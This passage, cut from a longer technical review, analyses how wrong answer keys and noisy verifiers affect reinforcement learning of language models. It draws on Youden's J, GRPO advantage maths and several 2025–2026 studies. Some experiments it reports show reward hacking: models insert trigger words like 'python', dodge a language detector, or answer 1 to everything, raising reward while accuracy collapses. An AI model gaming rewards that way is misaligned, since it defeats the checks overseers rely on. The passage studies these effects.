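- The policy already gives a right response some of the time. If $p$ is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, because there is nothing to reinforce.
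- Training has no KL penalty, a term in the loss that holds the policy close to its starting point.

With a KL penalty, the share of wrong responses settles at an intermediate value, below the starting share if $J$ is positive and above it if $J$ is negative. Random errors then affect the end point, because they reduce $J$, and a smaller positive $J$ lowers the share less.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, flipping rewards at random to produce different values of $J$. The model initially solved 12.8% of held-out problems. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at $J=0.7$, 13.4% at $J=0$ and 0.16% at $J=-0.1$. The sign of $J$ had the predicted effect, but the experiment did not settle the claim about the end point. The noisy runs had not caught up with the clean run when training stopped, and the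 researchers leave open whether they would have.

At $J=0.3$, a verifier that only erred by rejecting correct programs led to 16.0%, while one that only erred by accepting wrong programs led to 14.6%. The $\sigma$ in the equation explains this difference better than the $1/t$ and $1/t^2$ rates the researchers connect it to, because those rates would favour the second verifier. For a model that is wrong 87% of the time, the first verifier has a much smaller $\sigma$, so learning should begin more than twice as fast as with the second.

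The collapse at $J=-0.1$ was also much quicker than the equation suggests. At the model's starting accuracy, the harm should have proceeded at about a fifteenth of the speed of clean learning. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening policy may write more responses that exceed the length limit. These automatically earn zero, and the extra rejections would lower $J$ further.

### Why a wrong key differs from random noise

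A wrong key violates the first assumption. On its own question, it makes the verifier reject every right response, so the true positive rate is zero. If a fraction $f$ of the wrong responses match the key, the false positive rate is $f$ and

$$J=0-f=-f$$

In the balloon group, two of the three wrong rollouts match the key, so $f=2/3$ and $J$ is about −0.67. For an inactive reference, $f=0$, so $J=0$, which is the highest value $J$ can take.

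Sampling more rollouts does not correct for a wrong key. Independent verifier errors partly cancel out in a large group, but the errors from a wrong key all have the same cause, so a group of 64 rollouts would only give a more accurate estimate of the wrong update direction. Ordinary verifier errors can cluster too. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight rollouts, though some of this may reflect prompt difficulty.

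Another way to see the problem is that a wrong key gives perfectly reliable rewards for the wrong target. Let $s$ be the probability that the policy gives the stored answer. Treating all other answers as one class, the equation for a perfect verifier applies to $s$ just as it would to the probability of a right answer:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\eta\,[s(1-s)]^{3/2}$$

The policy would therefore learn 9 as quickly as a correct answer that it gave equally often at the start. In the inactive case, where $s=0$, there is no growth. Growth is fastest at $s=0.5$, and at the balloon problem's starting value of 0.25 it is about 65% as fast.

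Most datasets contain more sound questions than mislabelled ones, and an audit of the whole dataset would measure a pooled $J$. Let $r$ be the share of questions with a wrong key. A right response earns a reward only on a sound question, so the pooled true positive rate is $1-r$. A wrong response earns one only if it belongs to a mislabelled question and matches the key, so the pooled false positive rate is $rf$. Therefore

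$$J=1-r-rf$$

With $f=2/3$, $J$ is 0.83 for a dataset with 10% wrong keys and still 0.17 for one with 50%. The pooled $J$ reaches zero when the share of wrong keys, $r$, is $1/(1+f)$, or 60% in this example.

These figures assume that the policy is equally accurate on sound and mislabelled questions. This may not be true after difficulty filtering, which tends to keep hard questions with correct keys and easy questions with wrong ones. If 30% of the keys are wrong, $J$ would be 0.50 with equal accuracy. If the policy is instead right 30% of the time on the sound questions and 80% of the time on the mislabelled ones, $J$ falls to about 0.39, because more of its right responses are graded against a wrong key.

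A positive pooled $J$ does not guarantee that training succeeds, because GRPO only compares rollouts from the same question. Each question has its own $J$, which is 1 if the key is right and $-f$ if it is wrong. If questions had no influence on each other, the policy would learn the right answers to questions with a right key and the wrong answers to those with an active wrong reference, whatever the pooled $J$.

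Some results follow the pooled $J$. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, that reversed all the rewards on a share of the questions. Every wrong response to an affected question then earns a reward, so $f=1$ and $J$ reaches zero at $r=0.5$. Qwen2.5-7B learned well with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions and failed to learn at 50%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the pooled $J$ was still 0.4.

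An average can also hide harm to particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on programming tasks with naturally weak tests, which accept some wrong programs but still have a positive $J$ overall. As the theory predicts, rewards for wrong programs did not grow in any of the three model families. In two families they did not shrink either, even when training ran twice as long. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these programs were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify in advance by inspecting the tests.

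### How sound questions can rescue mislabelled ones

All the questions train the same parameters. If correctly labelled word problems teach a policy to distinguish "bought" from "brought", it will be more likely to answer 6 on the balloon problem, even though it is rewarded there for answering 9. The policy's answers to mislabelled questions can therefore improve because of what it learns from other questions.

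Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, half of them with wrong reference answers. For each question, they compared the most common answer among the policy's rollouts with the true answer. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar pace on the correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, a pattern they call early correctness coherence. Accuracy passed 60% with active wrong references and 70% with inactive ones, so the policy's most common answers became more reliable than the answer key, which was right half the time. Later, accuracy on the correctly labelled questions kept improving, while accuracy on the mislabelled ones fell behind.

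They explain the pattern with a theorem about the log-ratio

$$L_t(x)=\log\frac{\pi_t(y^\star\mid x)}{\pi_t(\tilde y\mid x)}$$

where $y^\star$ is the true answer, $\tilde y$ is the stored wrong one and $t$ counts training steps. When $L_t$ rises, the true answer is gaining on the wrong one. The theorem assumes that the true answer is more likely at the start, as it is in the balloon example. It also assumes that making the right answers to sound questions more likely tends to do the same for the right answers to mislabelled questions. The strength of this transfer is $\gamma$, a lower bound on the average inner product of the two gradients. A positive inner product means that an update that helps one question also helps the other.

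The sound questions push $L_t$ up and the wrong keys push it down. If $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on sound and mislabelled questions, the net push is

$$\Delta=\gamma(1-r)\,G_c-r\,G_n$$

This is zero at a critical share of wrong keys,

$$r_c=\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c+G_n}$$

If $r$ is below $r_c$ and each group has enough rollouts, $L_t$ grows with high probability at least in proportion to $\Delta$, apart from a sampling error that shrinks with more rollouts. If $r$ is clearly above $r_c$, the wrong answers come to dominate. When $G_c$ and $G_n$ are equal, half the keys can be wrong at $\gamma=1$, a third at $\gamma=0.5$, and a fifth at $\gamma=0.25$.

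The theorem explains how a rescue could work but does not give a usable safety limit, because $\gamma$ depends on the model and the questions, and nobody choosing a dataset would know its value. The formula discounts the help from sound questions by $\gamma$ but does not discount the harm from wrong keys. That is reasonable if the wrong keys all encourage the same mistake. If they are unrelated, a wrong answer to one question should do little harm to the others, and the true limit would be higher. The theorem covers only the early phase of training, so it doesn't explain why the two groups of questions later separate.

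Some of the early improvement may also have little to do with mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base has not been trained to follow instructions, and one of the first things it learns is probably to finish its solutions and state the answer in the expected form. That would raise accuracy on all questions, whether or not their keys are right. This improvement would still count as transfer under the theorem, but it would stop once the model had learned the format.

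Yang and colleagues also derive a version of the theorem with a KL penalty. In their formula, the penalty lowers the critical share whenever the original model favours the true answer, which would make wrong keys more dangerous. This conflicts with the analysis by Rad and colleagues, which is more convincing on this point. The penalty has no effect until the policy moves away from the original model. If the wrong answer then becomes more likely, the penalty pulls the policy back toward the true one.

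Correctly labelled questions do not always make up for mislabelled ones. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with 0 to 90% of the labels corrupted. Once half or more of the labels were wrong, Llama's performance on new mathematics problems deteriorated, as did Qwen's on new graph problems, a subject that its earlier training had barely covered. Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong labels as with clean ones, so the model must have been producing the wrong reference answers, probably by memorising them question by question.

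In the same study, Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. This may explain the difference between the models. A policy that gets correctly labelled questions right by memorising their answers learns little that would help on a mislabelled one, which means that $\gamma$ in the theorem is close to zero.

A model cannot recover from wrong keys if every key is wrong. Zhu and Kang trained a model entirely on wrong answers drawn from its own mistakes, and its average reward was 149% higher than with the correct answers. The model tended to get these questions wrong, so its own errors were easier to match than the correct answers. The variety of its responses, measured by entropy, was also 9% lower on average, as the model became more certain of mistakes it already made.

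The most extreme active reference is one that the policy supplies itself, as in methods that have no stored answers and use the most common answer among the rollouts as the key. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training on all such labels with training on only the correct ones. The first run improved briefly and then deteriorated rapidly, while the second remained stable, so the wrong labels were the main cause of the failure.

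*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained with majority-vote labels, eventually answered 1 to almost every question, although 1 was the true answer to only about 2.4% of them. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. A stored key can't cause quite the same collapse, because it doesn't change when the policy gets worse. The share of wrong keys stays at $r$, and right answers still earn reward on the questions with correct keys.

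### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Answering 1 to everything worked because that response earned a reward on every question. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of problem in a controlled setting. It distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether a response is right, from systematic errors, which depend on something in the question or response. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, so the error rate may change greatly during training.

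The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, for example $332.419-993.538+740.756$. A program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could introduce specific errors into the reward and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with four rollouts per problem. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of test problems, respectively. The table shows the percentages after training.

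| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
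| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, the model learns more slowly but reaches about the same accuracy as it would with clean training, although OLMo remained well below its clean result when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stops short of that level. In a collapse, the model loses ability it had before training. A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same three outcomes.

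The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, because the models learned to avoid them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo filled its responses with repeated words that fooled the language detector. Accuracy then improved in both cases, though after a longer delay.

False positives had more varied effects. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the models learned to begin with that word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every response contained the word and so earned a reward, the models had little left to learn from. With "python" as the trigger, the models wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, which was usually the wrong number.

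The plateau and the collapse also left the models with different abilities. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the "Certainly" version of Qwen solved 90.0% of problems at least once (a measure called pass@16), compared with 91.0% after clean training, but it solved them less consistently. The "python" version solved only 4.0% at least once.

Youden's $J$ would not have predicted the collapse. The verifier with the "python" trigger accepted every right answer, so its true positive rate was always 1 and $J$ could never fall below zero. At first most responses did not contain the word, so $J$ was well above zero, and the theory of random errors predicts slower learning in that case. The prediction fails here because the undeserved rewards all went to one kind of response, which the policy could learn to produce.

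Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes by how common the trigger is at the start of training and by its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would receive from a perfect verifier. It is positive when those responses are better than the rest of their groups and negative when they are worse. The researchers trained models with 51 different three-word triggers. "To the result", which usually appears in sound reasoning, had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and the model's true reward levelled off at 0.68. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat the prompt endlessly, and its true reward fell to 0.02. "Let me verify" had a similarly negative conditional advantage but was less than half as common, and it did almost no damage.

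A trigger that never appears has no effect. When the researchers started from an instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python", training went as it would have with a perfect verifier. The trigger was inactive, just as a wrong reference is when no rollout matches it.

An active wrong key resembles the "python" trigger on its own question. For the balloon question, the trigger is the final answer 9, which a quarter of the rollouts contain. Its conditional advantage is −1.29 (see the first table) because every response that ends in 9 is wrong. The wrong key is worse in one respect, because it doesn't reward right answers, while the "python" verifier still did. An inactive wrong key is more like a verifier that rejects everything in one subject. Egashira and colleagues note that training on that subject can then only plateau.

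The comparison changes with many questions, because a response containing "python" earned a reward on all of them, but answering 9 earns one only on the balloon problem. A policy would have to learn each unrelated wrong key separately, while the correctly keyed questions kept rewarding correct reasoning. Gupta and Joshi accordingly group wrong references with errors that a policy cannot exploit, which tend to reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. This seems right for scattered mistakes, whose overall effect should be closer to a delay or a modest loss than to a collapse.

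Wrong keys that share a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can match many of them with one habit. In the experiment with approximate answers, a verifier that accepted only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted both. The models still ended up less accurate, probably because they learned to err in that direction. BIRD's reference queries with a missing DISTINCT also err in only one direction, since counting duplicates can make a total too high but never too low. A policy that always left out the keyword would match all these faulty references and lose reward only on questions with correct references where duplicates change the result.

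## How much accuracy is lost to wrong answer keys

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a policy loses when its answer key is wrong. In 2025 and 2026, several groups reported that models trained on heavily corrupted rewards did almost as well as models trained on clean ones. Zhu and Kang replied that wrong labels are destructive, and that the best-known opposing result came from labels that were partly right. The experiments differed in what they corrupted, which models they trained and how long they trained them, and the losses they measured differ less than the papers' titles suggest.

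### Large gains from wrong labels

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems and varied only the reward between runs. To make wrong labels, they sampled 64 responses to each problem from the model before training and took the most common answer. They kept the problems where this answer was wrong and rewarded rollouts that matched it. The model had produced all these wrong references itself, so they were all active. Comparison runs rewarded correct answers, majority-vote answers whether right or wrong, any response with a boxed answer, or a random half of all responses.

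Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a widely used test of 500 competition problems. The table shows how much each reward added.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 29.1 |
| Majority-vote labels | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

By this measure, replacing every correct label with a wrong one cost 5 points.

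Much of the gain came from the model writing code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its responses and predicted the output without being able to run it. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with wrong labels or the other flawed rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 90%. Averaged across rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

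Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to this and similar papers. They compared the papers' scores with official or standardised evaluations of the same models, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. The gain over a low starting score is therefore a poor measure of what the model learned from the labels. The difference in score between training on wrong labels and training on correct ones is more informative, because both runs could benefit from the same easy improvements.

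Writing code does not fully explain the gains from training on wrong labels. When Shao and colleagues rewarded matches with the wrong label only if the response contained no Python, the model gained just as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. They suggest two reasons why wrong labels can still help. First, many are close to the true answer, so the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. Second, a rollout can match a label only if it finishes and states an answer that the verifier can extract, so even a wrong label rewards doing both.

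The gains also depended on the model and the test. With wrong labels, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data, correct labels worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards and need not reflect improved capability.

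### Reversed rewards and noisy tests

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) left the labels unchanged and reversed the rewards for all rollouts on a random share of questions. In these PPO experiments, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated more reversals than Llama-3.1-8B. With 40% of the questions affected, Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a best of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean training, a loss of 3.8 points.

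That starting score makes the result look more impressive than it is. Shao and colleagues measured the same model at 41.6% on the same test with a different prompt, so more than half of the 67-point rise may come from learning to present answers in the form the grader expects. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "we know that", without checking its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the model kept reasoning until it ran out of space. Since a reward that ignores the answer can bring the model to 70%, reaching 72% with many reversed rewards is weak evidence that the model handles false information well. Lv and colleagues similarly conclude that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had, and they claim robustness only for models that reason well to begin with.

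The model also probably saw no problem twice, so it had no chance to memorise wrong answers. Lv and colleagues show the first 150 training steps, by which time accuracy had levelled off. With a batch size of 128, those steps cover at most about 19,200 of the 57,000 problems. A wrong key does more harm when training repeats a question and rewards the same mistake again.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP dataset. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that a program passes. In the main experiment, they reversed all the test results in each group of rollouts with a fixed probability (the noise rate). Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower from 40%. These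 figures are imprecise because the validation set has only 90 problems. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

A short calculation shows why the policy can tolerate this noise. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage $A_i$ into $-A_i$. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A_i+p(-A_i)=(1-2p)A_i$$

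At 20% noise, the update keeps 60% of its strength on average and still points in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so over several passes the policy received the correct reward on every problem most of the time. In Rad and colleagues' terms, Youden's $J$ was positive for every problem. But a wrong key repeats the same error on every pass, and Plesner and colleagues say their experiments do not model such persistent errors.

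Errors that affected rollouts or test results individually did more damage than errors that affected a whole group. At a 10% error rate, individual errors lowered the best scores of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while group-wide errors lowered them by 0.5 to 1.4. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but the way GRPO computes advantages offers a plausible reason for the difference. If the results of eight correct programs are all reversed, their rewards remain equal and the policy doesn't change. If only one result is reversed, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 and the policy learns to avoid a correct solution.

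Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for clean training. A real verifier can therefore do far more harm than moderate random noise. The two verifiers differ in both the number and the kind of errors they make, so this comparison can't show whether number or kind matters more.

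*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studies medical, legal and financial tasks graded against a list of criteria instead of an answer key. Two inexpensive choices of grader led to scores averaging 1 to 3 points below those from the best grader tested, and grading cost an estimated 98.8% to 99.7% less than with leading models. Very weak graders sometimes left the policy worse than before training. These results are useful for understanding imperfect grading, but they provide little evidence about wrong references, because the criteria stayed the same.

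### Rechecking the supposedly wrong labels

Zhu and Kang examined a random 20 of the supposedly wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used and found that eight were right. They then built a procedure to remove right answers from the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem, and a rule-based program compared each label with the list. GPT-5 then judged the labels that had not matched, in case the program had missed an equivalent form. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand, revised the instructions to fix the errors they found, and repeated the check on a new sample. The last sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

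Zhu and Kang used this procedure to find that 16.4% of the labels were right. Removing those left 12,769 problems whose labels were judged wrong, though some may be right. If only 16.4% of the original labels were right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right ones only about 1% of the time. The hand checks would also miss a valid answer that GPT-5 Pro had left off its list, unless the researchers solved the problem themselves. Any right labels left in the set would make the measured damage too small.

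They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and three passes through the data. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition, after training on wrong labels than after training on correct ones. The AIME and AMC scores include AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which appeared after the model's weights were final, so memorised test answers can't explain the whole loss.

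With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong labels still did better than the untrained model, so "destructive" here means worse than training on correct labels. The small gain probably had little to do with the labels' content, since a format reward, given for putting an answer in a box, worked as well or better. Where the two differed, accuracy was 1.2 to 5.6 points lower with wrong labels.

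Random labels did much more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random integers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though they stopped after two passes. This is surprising because a policy would rarely match a random number, and a reference that no rollout matches should have little effect. Accidental matches may explain the harm. A single match among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87, and groups without a match contribute nothing, so the policy would have learned mostly from strong rewards for arbitrary wrong answers.

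Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong labels. The average loss in accuracy across the tests rose steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. In the detailed results, the losses for the fully wrong set were 8.6 points on MATH-500, 11.4 on AIME and 8.9 on AMC, slightly different from the main figures. Differences of about a point may therefore mean little, so the loss at 10% is hard to distinguish from zero, but the losses at high shares are much larger.

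#### Pass@k, response length and confirmation bias

Training on wrong labels made the model slightly better at its first attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. With more than one attempt per problem, its pass@k was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's. The model trained on correct labels solved the most problems at every $k$.

The model trained on wrong labels also gave shorter responses. On AIME problems, they averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after training on correct labels. Even with only 10% wrong labels, responses were 76 tokens shorter. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign of weaker reasoning. That is plausible for hard competition problems, though shorter solutions are not always worse.

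They explain these results as a confirmation bias loop. The wrong labels were the model's own usual mistakes, so it matched them easily and its average reward was 149% higher. Each reward made the mistake more likely, and the policy tried fewer alternatives that might have led to the right answer. The lower pass@k fits this account well, because a policy that keeps giving the same wrong answer gains little from more attempts.

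The higher reward is weaker evidence because it follows from how Shao and colleagues chose the labels. An answer that was the most common of 64 responses is easy to match, whether or not matching it does any harm. These labels also make the test severe, because real answer keys include inactive errors, which would not start the loop.

### Human errors in BIRD

Zhu and Kang's second experiment used errors that people had actually made. They compared training on the original version of 600 items from BIRD, the Text2SQL dataset, with training on their corrected version. They had found faults in 62% of the original items. The model could refine its query over several turns, and it earned a reward of 1 if the final query returned the same results as the reference query. Training ran for ten passes through the data. They repeated the comparison with five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters,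 from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families.

All five models did better after training on the corrected items, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. A method designed to correct for known error rates did not consistently close these gaps. This is the most useful evidence for anyone with an ordinary dataset, because the errors are real and the result holds across several model families. However, Zhu and Kang corrected whole items, so some of the gain may come from clearer questions and more accurate background notes rather than from corrected reference answers.

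They tested the models on Arcwise's corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, and two of the authors checked the corrections. The original test set could have hidden the damage. Suppose that some reference queries in both the training set and the original test set wrongly leave out DISTINCT. A model trained on the original references learns to leave it out too, and the test marks its wrong queries as right. A model trained on corrected references writes the right queries, but the test marks them as wrong.

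This error can reverse a comparison. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, 15 of the reference answers share the error.

| Training references | Right on the 85 sound items | Right on the 15 faulty items | Repeats the error on the 15 faulty items | Score on the faulty test | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 2 | 10 | 65 | 57 |
| Corrected | 60 | 10 | 1 | 61 | 70 |

The model trained on corrected references is 13 points better but appears 4 points worse. Unrelated errors in the test would be less misleading because neither model would match them often. They would lower both scores and shrink the gap without reversing it.

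The corrected test set still contained errors. Jin and Zhu later found about 100 more faulty items than Arcwise had corrected. If the two versions of each model were equally unlikely to match these remaining errors, the true gaps are somewhat larger than the measured ones. If some of the errors follow the same patterns as the training errors, the models trained on the original items would match them more often, and the measured gaps would understate the damage even further.

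### Why the measured losses differ

The table compares the main results with clean training in the same study.

| Study | Fault | Policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | All test results reversed for 20% of groups, chosen afresh each time | Qwen3 8B | Under 1 point on MBPP |
| Lv and colleagues | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8 points on MATH-500 |
| Shao and colleagues | Labels meant to be all wrong, of which about 16% were right | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.0 points on MATH-500 |
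| Zhu and Kang | 50% wrong labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 3 points on MATH-500 |
| Zhu and Kang | 100% wrong labels | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.0 points on MATH-500 |
| Zhu and Kang | Original BIRD items, 62% faulty | Five models | 5.7 to 12.1 points on BIRD Mini-Dev |

In mathematics, the two sides report fairly similar losses under similar conditions. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of about 3 points with half the labels wrong, and Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points with 40% of the rewards reversed. They describe these losses very differently, partly because Lv and colleagues compare theirs with a rise of 67 points, while Zhu and Kang compare theirs with what correct labels would have achieved.

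Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, attribute most of the remaining disagreement to differences in the kind of noise. The studies that report robustness reversed labels at random, while Zhu and Kang's mathematics labels followed the model's own mistakes. This distinction is sound because random reversals do not consistently favour any one wrong answer.

The BIRD result fits this explanation less well, since its errors came from human annotators and not from models. Two features of the experiment may account for the large gaps. Some of the errors follow patterns, such as the missing DISTINCT, that a policy can learn and apply to other queries. The models also trained on the same 600 items ten times, while Lv and colleagues' model probably trained on each problem at most once.

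The policy matters as well, since the 40% that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated would have ruined Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in which researchers trained a policy used a Qwen model, so claims about how much noise language models tolerate are mostly based on Qwen. Training settings can matter just as much. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random reversals lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty but lacked the clipping that normally limits each update, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

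The accuracy gap between models trained on wrong labels and those trained on correct labels tends to widen with longer training. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs, the model trained on wrong labels reached its best average score around step 200 and then declined, while the model trained on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. Stopping early would have made wrong labels look less harmful. Reporting each run's best score, as Lv and colleagues do, would have had the same effect because it leaves out any later decline. A developer needs a trustworthy test set to identify the best point to stop.

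Label contamination explains part, but perhaps not most, of the difference between the 5-point loss in *Spurious Rewards* and the 9-point loss in Zhu and Kang. In Zhu and Kang's results, the average loss grew by a little under one point for each additional 10% of wrong labels. At that rate, having 16.4% of the labels right would reduce the loss by about 1.5 points, leaving about 2.5 points of the difference unexplained. Contamination could explain more if the loss does not grow so evenly or if the right labels were unusually helpful. But training length and other differences in setup could easily account for the rest, so Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid mainly because of contamination. Their stronger point is that wrong labels taught the model nothing useful beyond the answer format.

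### Conflicts that remain

That point conflicts with the results of Shao and colleagues, who found that wrong labels raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 24.1 points and a format reward raised it by only 13.8. Zhu and Kang found wrong labels equal to or worse than the format reward. The right labels in the earlier set could have helped, but 16% of the labels seems too few to explain a 10-point difference. On AIME 2024, Shao and colleagues found almost no difference, with gains of 10.2 points from wrong labels and 10.3 from the format reward. The advantage they found for wrong labels on MATH-500 may therefore be due more to that test than to the labels.

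Researchers also disagree about why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1 and so never restricts it. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, which strengthens the model's existing habits, including writing code. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

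*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), by contrast, attributes the gains from wrong rewards to test problems that the model had already seen. It tested random rewards, reversed rewards and wrong majority-vote labels. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the evidence, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that seem to retrieve memorised answers. It treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, but the model may have learned to solve some of them in another way.

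*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation, in which clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy (how varied its responses are) and carries little information about which responses are good. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, and note that gains have also appeared in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain. The dispute matters for wrong answer keys mainly because almost any reward can look useful on a test that the model has partly memorised.

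Studies also disagree about whether reward errors do more harm when they affect single responses or all the responses to a question. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single responses only to slow learning, with minimal effect on the final result. Plesner and colleagues found that errors on single responses did more harm than errors across a group in programming tasks. The two studies used different algorithms and tasks. Lv and colleagues give no measurements for single-response errors, so Plesner and colleagues' evidence is better, though it comes from few runs.

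It is also unclear whether a small share of wrong keys does measurable harm. Zhu and Kang conclude that no share is safe, while Lv and colleagues saw little difference from clean training when the share was low. These findings may be compatible, because a small loss is hard to detect on a small test. When a model solves about 75% of MATH-500, the standard error from testing on 500 problems is about 1.9 points, which is larger than the average loss of 1.5 points that Zhu and Kang report for 10% wrong labels. Detecting such a loss reliably would take repeated training runs and a larger test with verified answers.

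## Copying the reference and reasoning backwards from it

A wrong answer key in GRPO can only reinforce text that the policy wrote itself. SFT instead trains the policy on every token of the stored response, so it learns any erroneous steps in that response, even ones it would never have taken itself.

Suppose the balloon problem comes with the worked solution "Jake brought 6 balloons and bought 3 more, so he brought 6 + 3 = 9." The opening words are true and the arithmetic is correct, but the solution should not have added the numbers. SFT pushes hardest on the target tokens to which the policy gives the lowest probability. If the policy gives a target token probability $p$, the loss pushes up that token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) with a force of $1-p$. A plus sign with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99, while the final 9 gets a push near zero because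 it is almost certain after "6 + 3 =". When the policy is already likely to avoid the reference's error, SFT therefore pushes hardest at that error.

### Fine-tuning on flawed solutions

Even so, models often improve when they copy solutions with wrong final answers. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, the solutions with wrong answers, or human-written solutions. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's best accuracy in per cent. Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, has no human-written solutions.

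| Test | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answer | Model solutions, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
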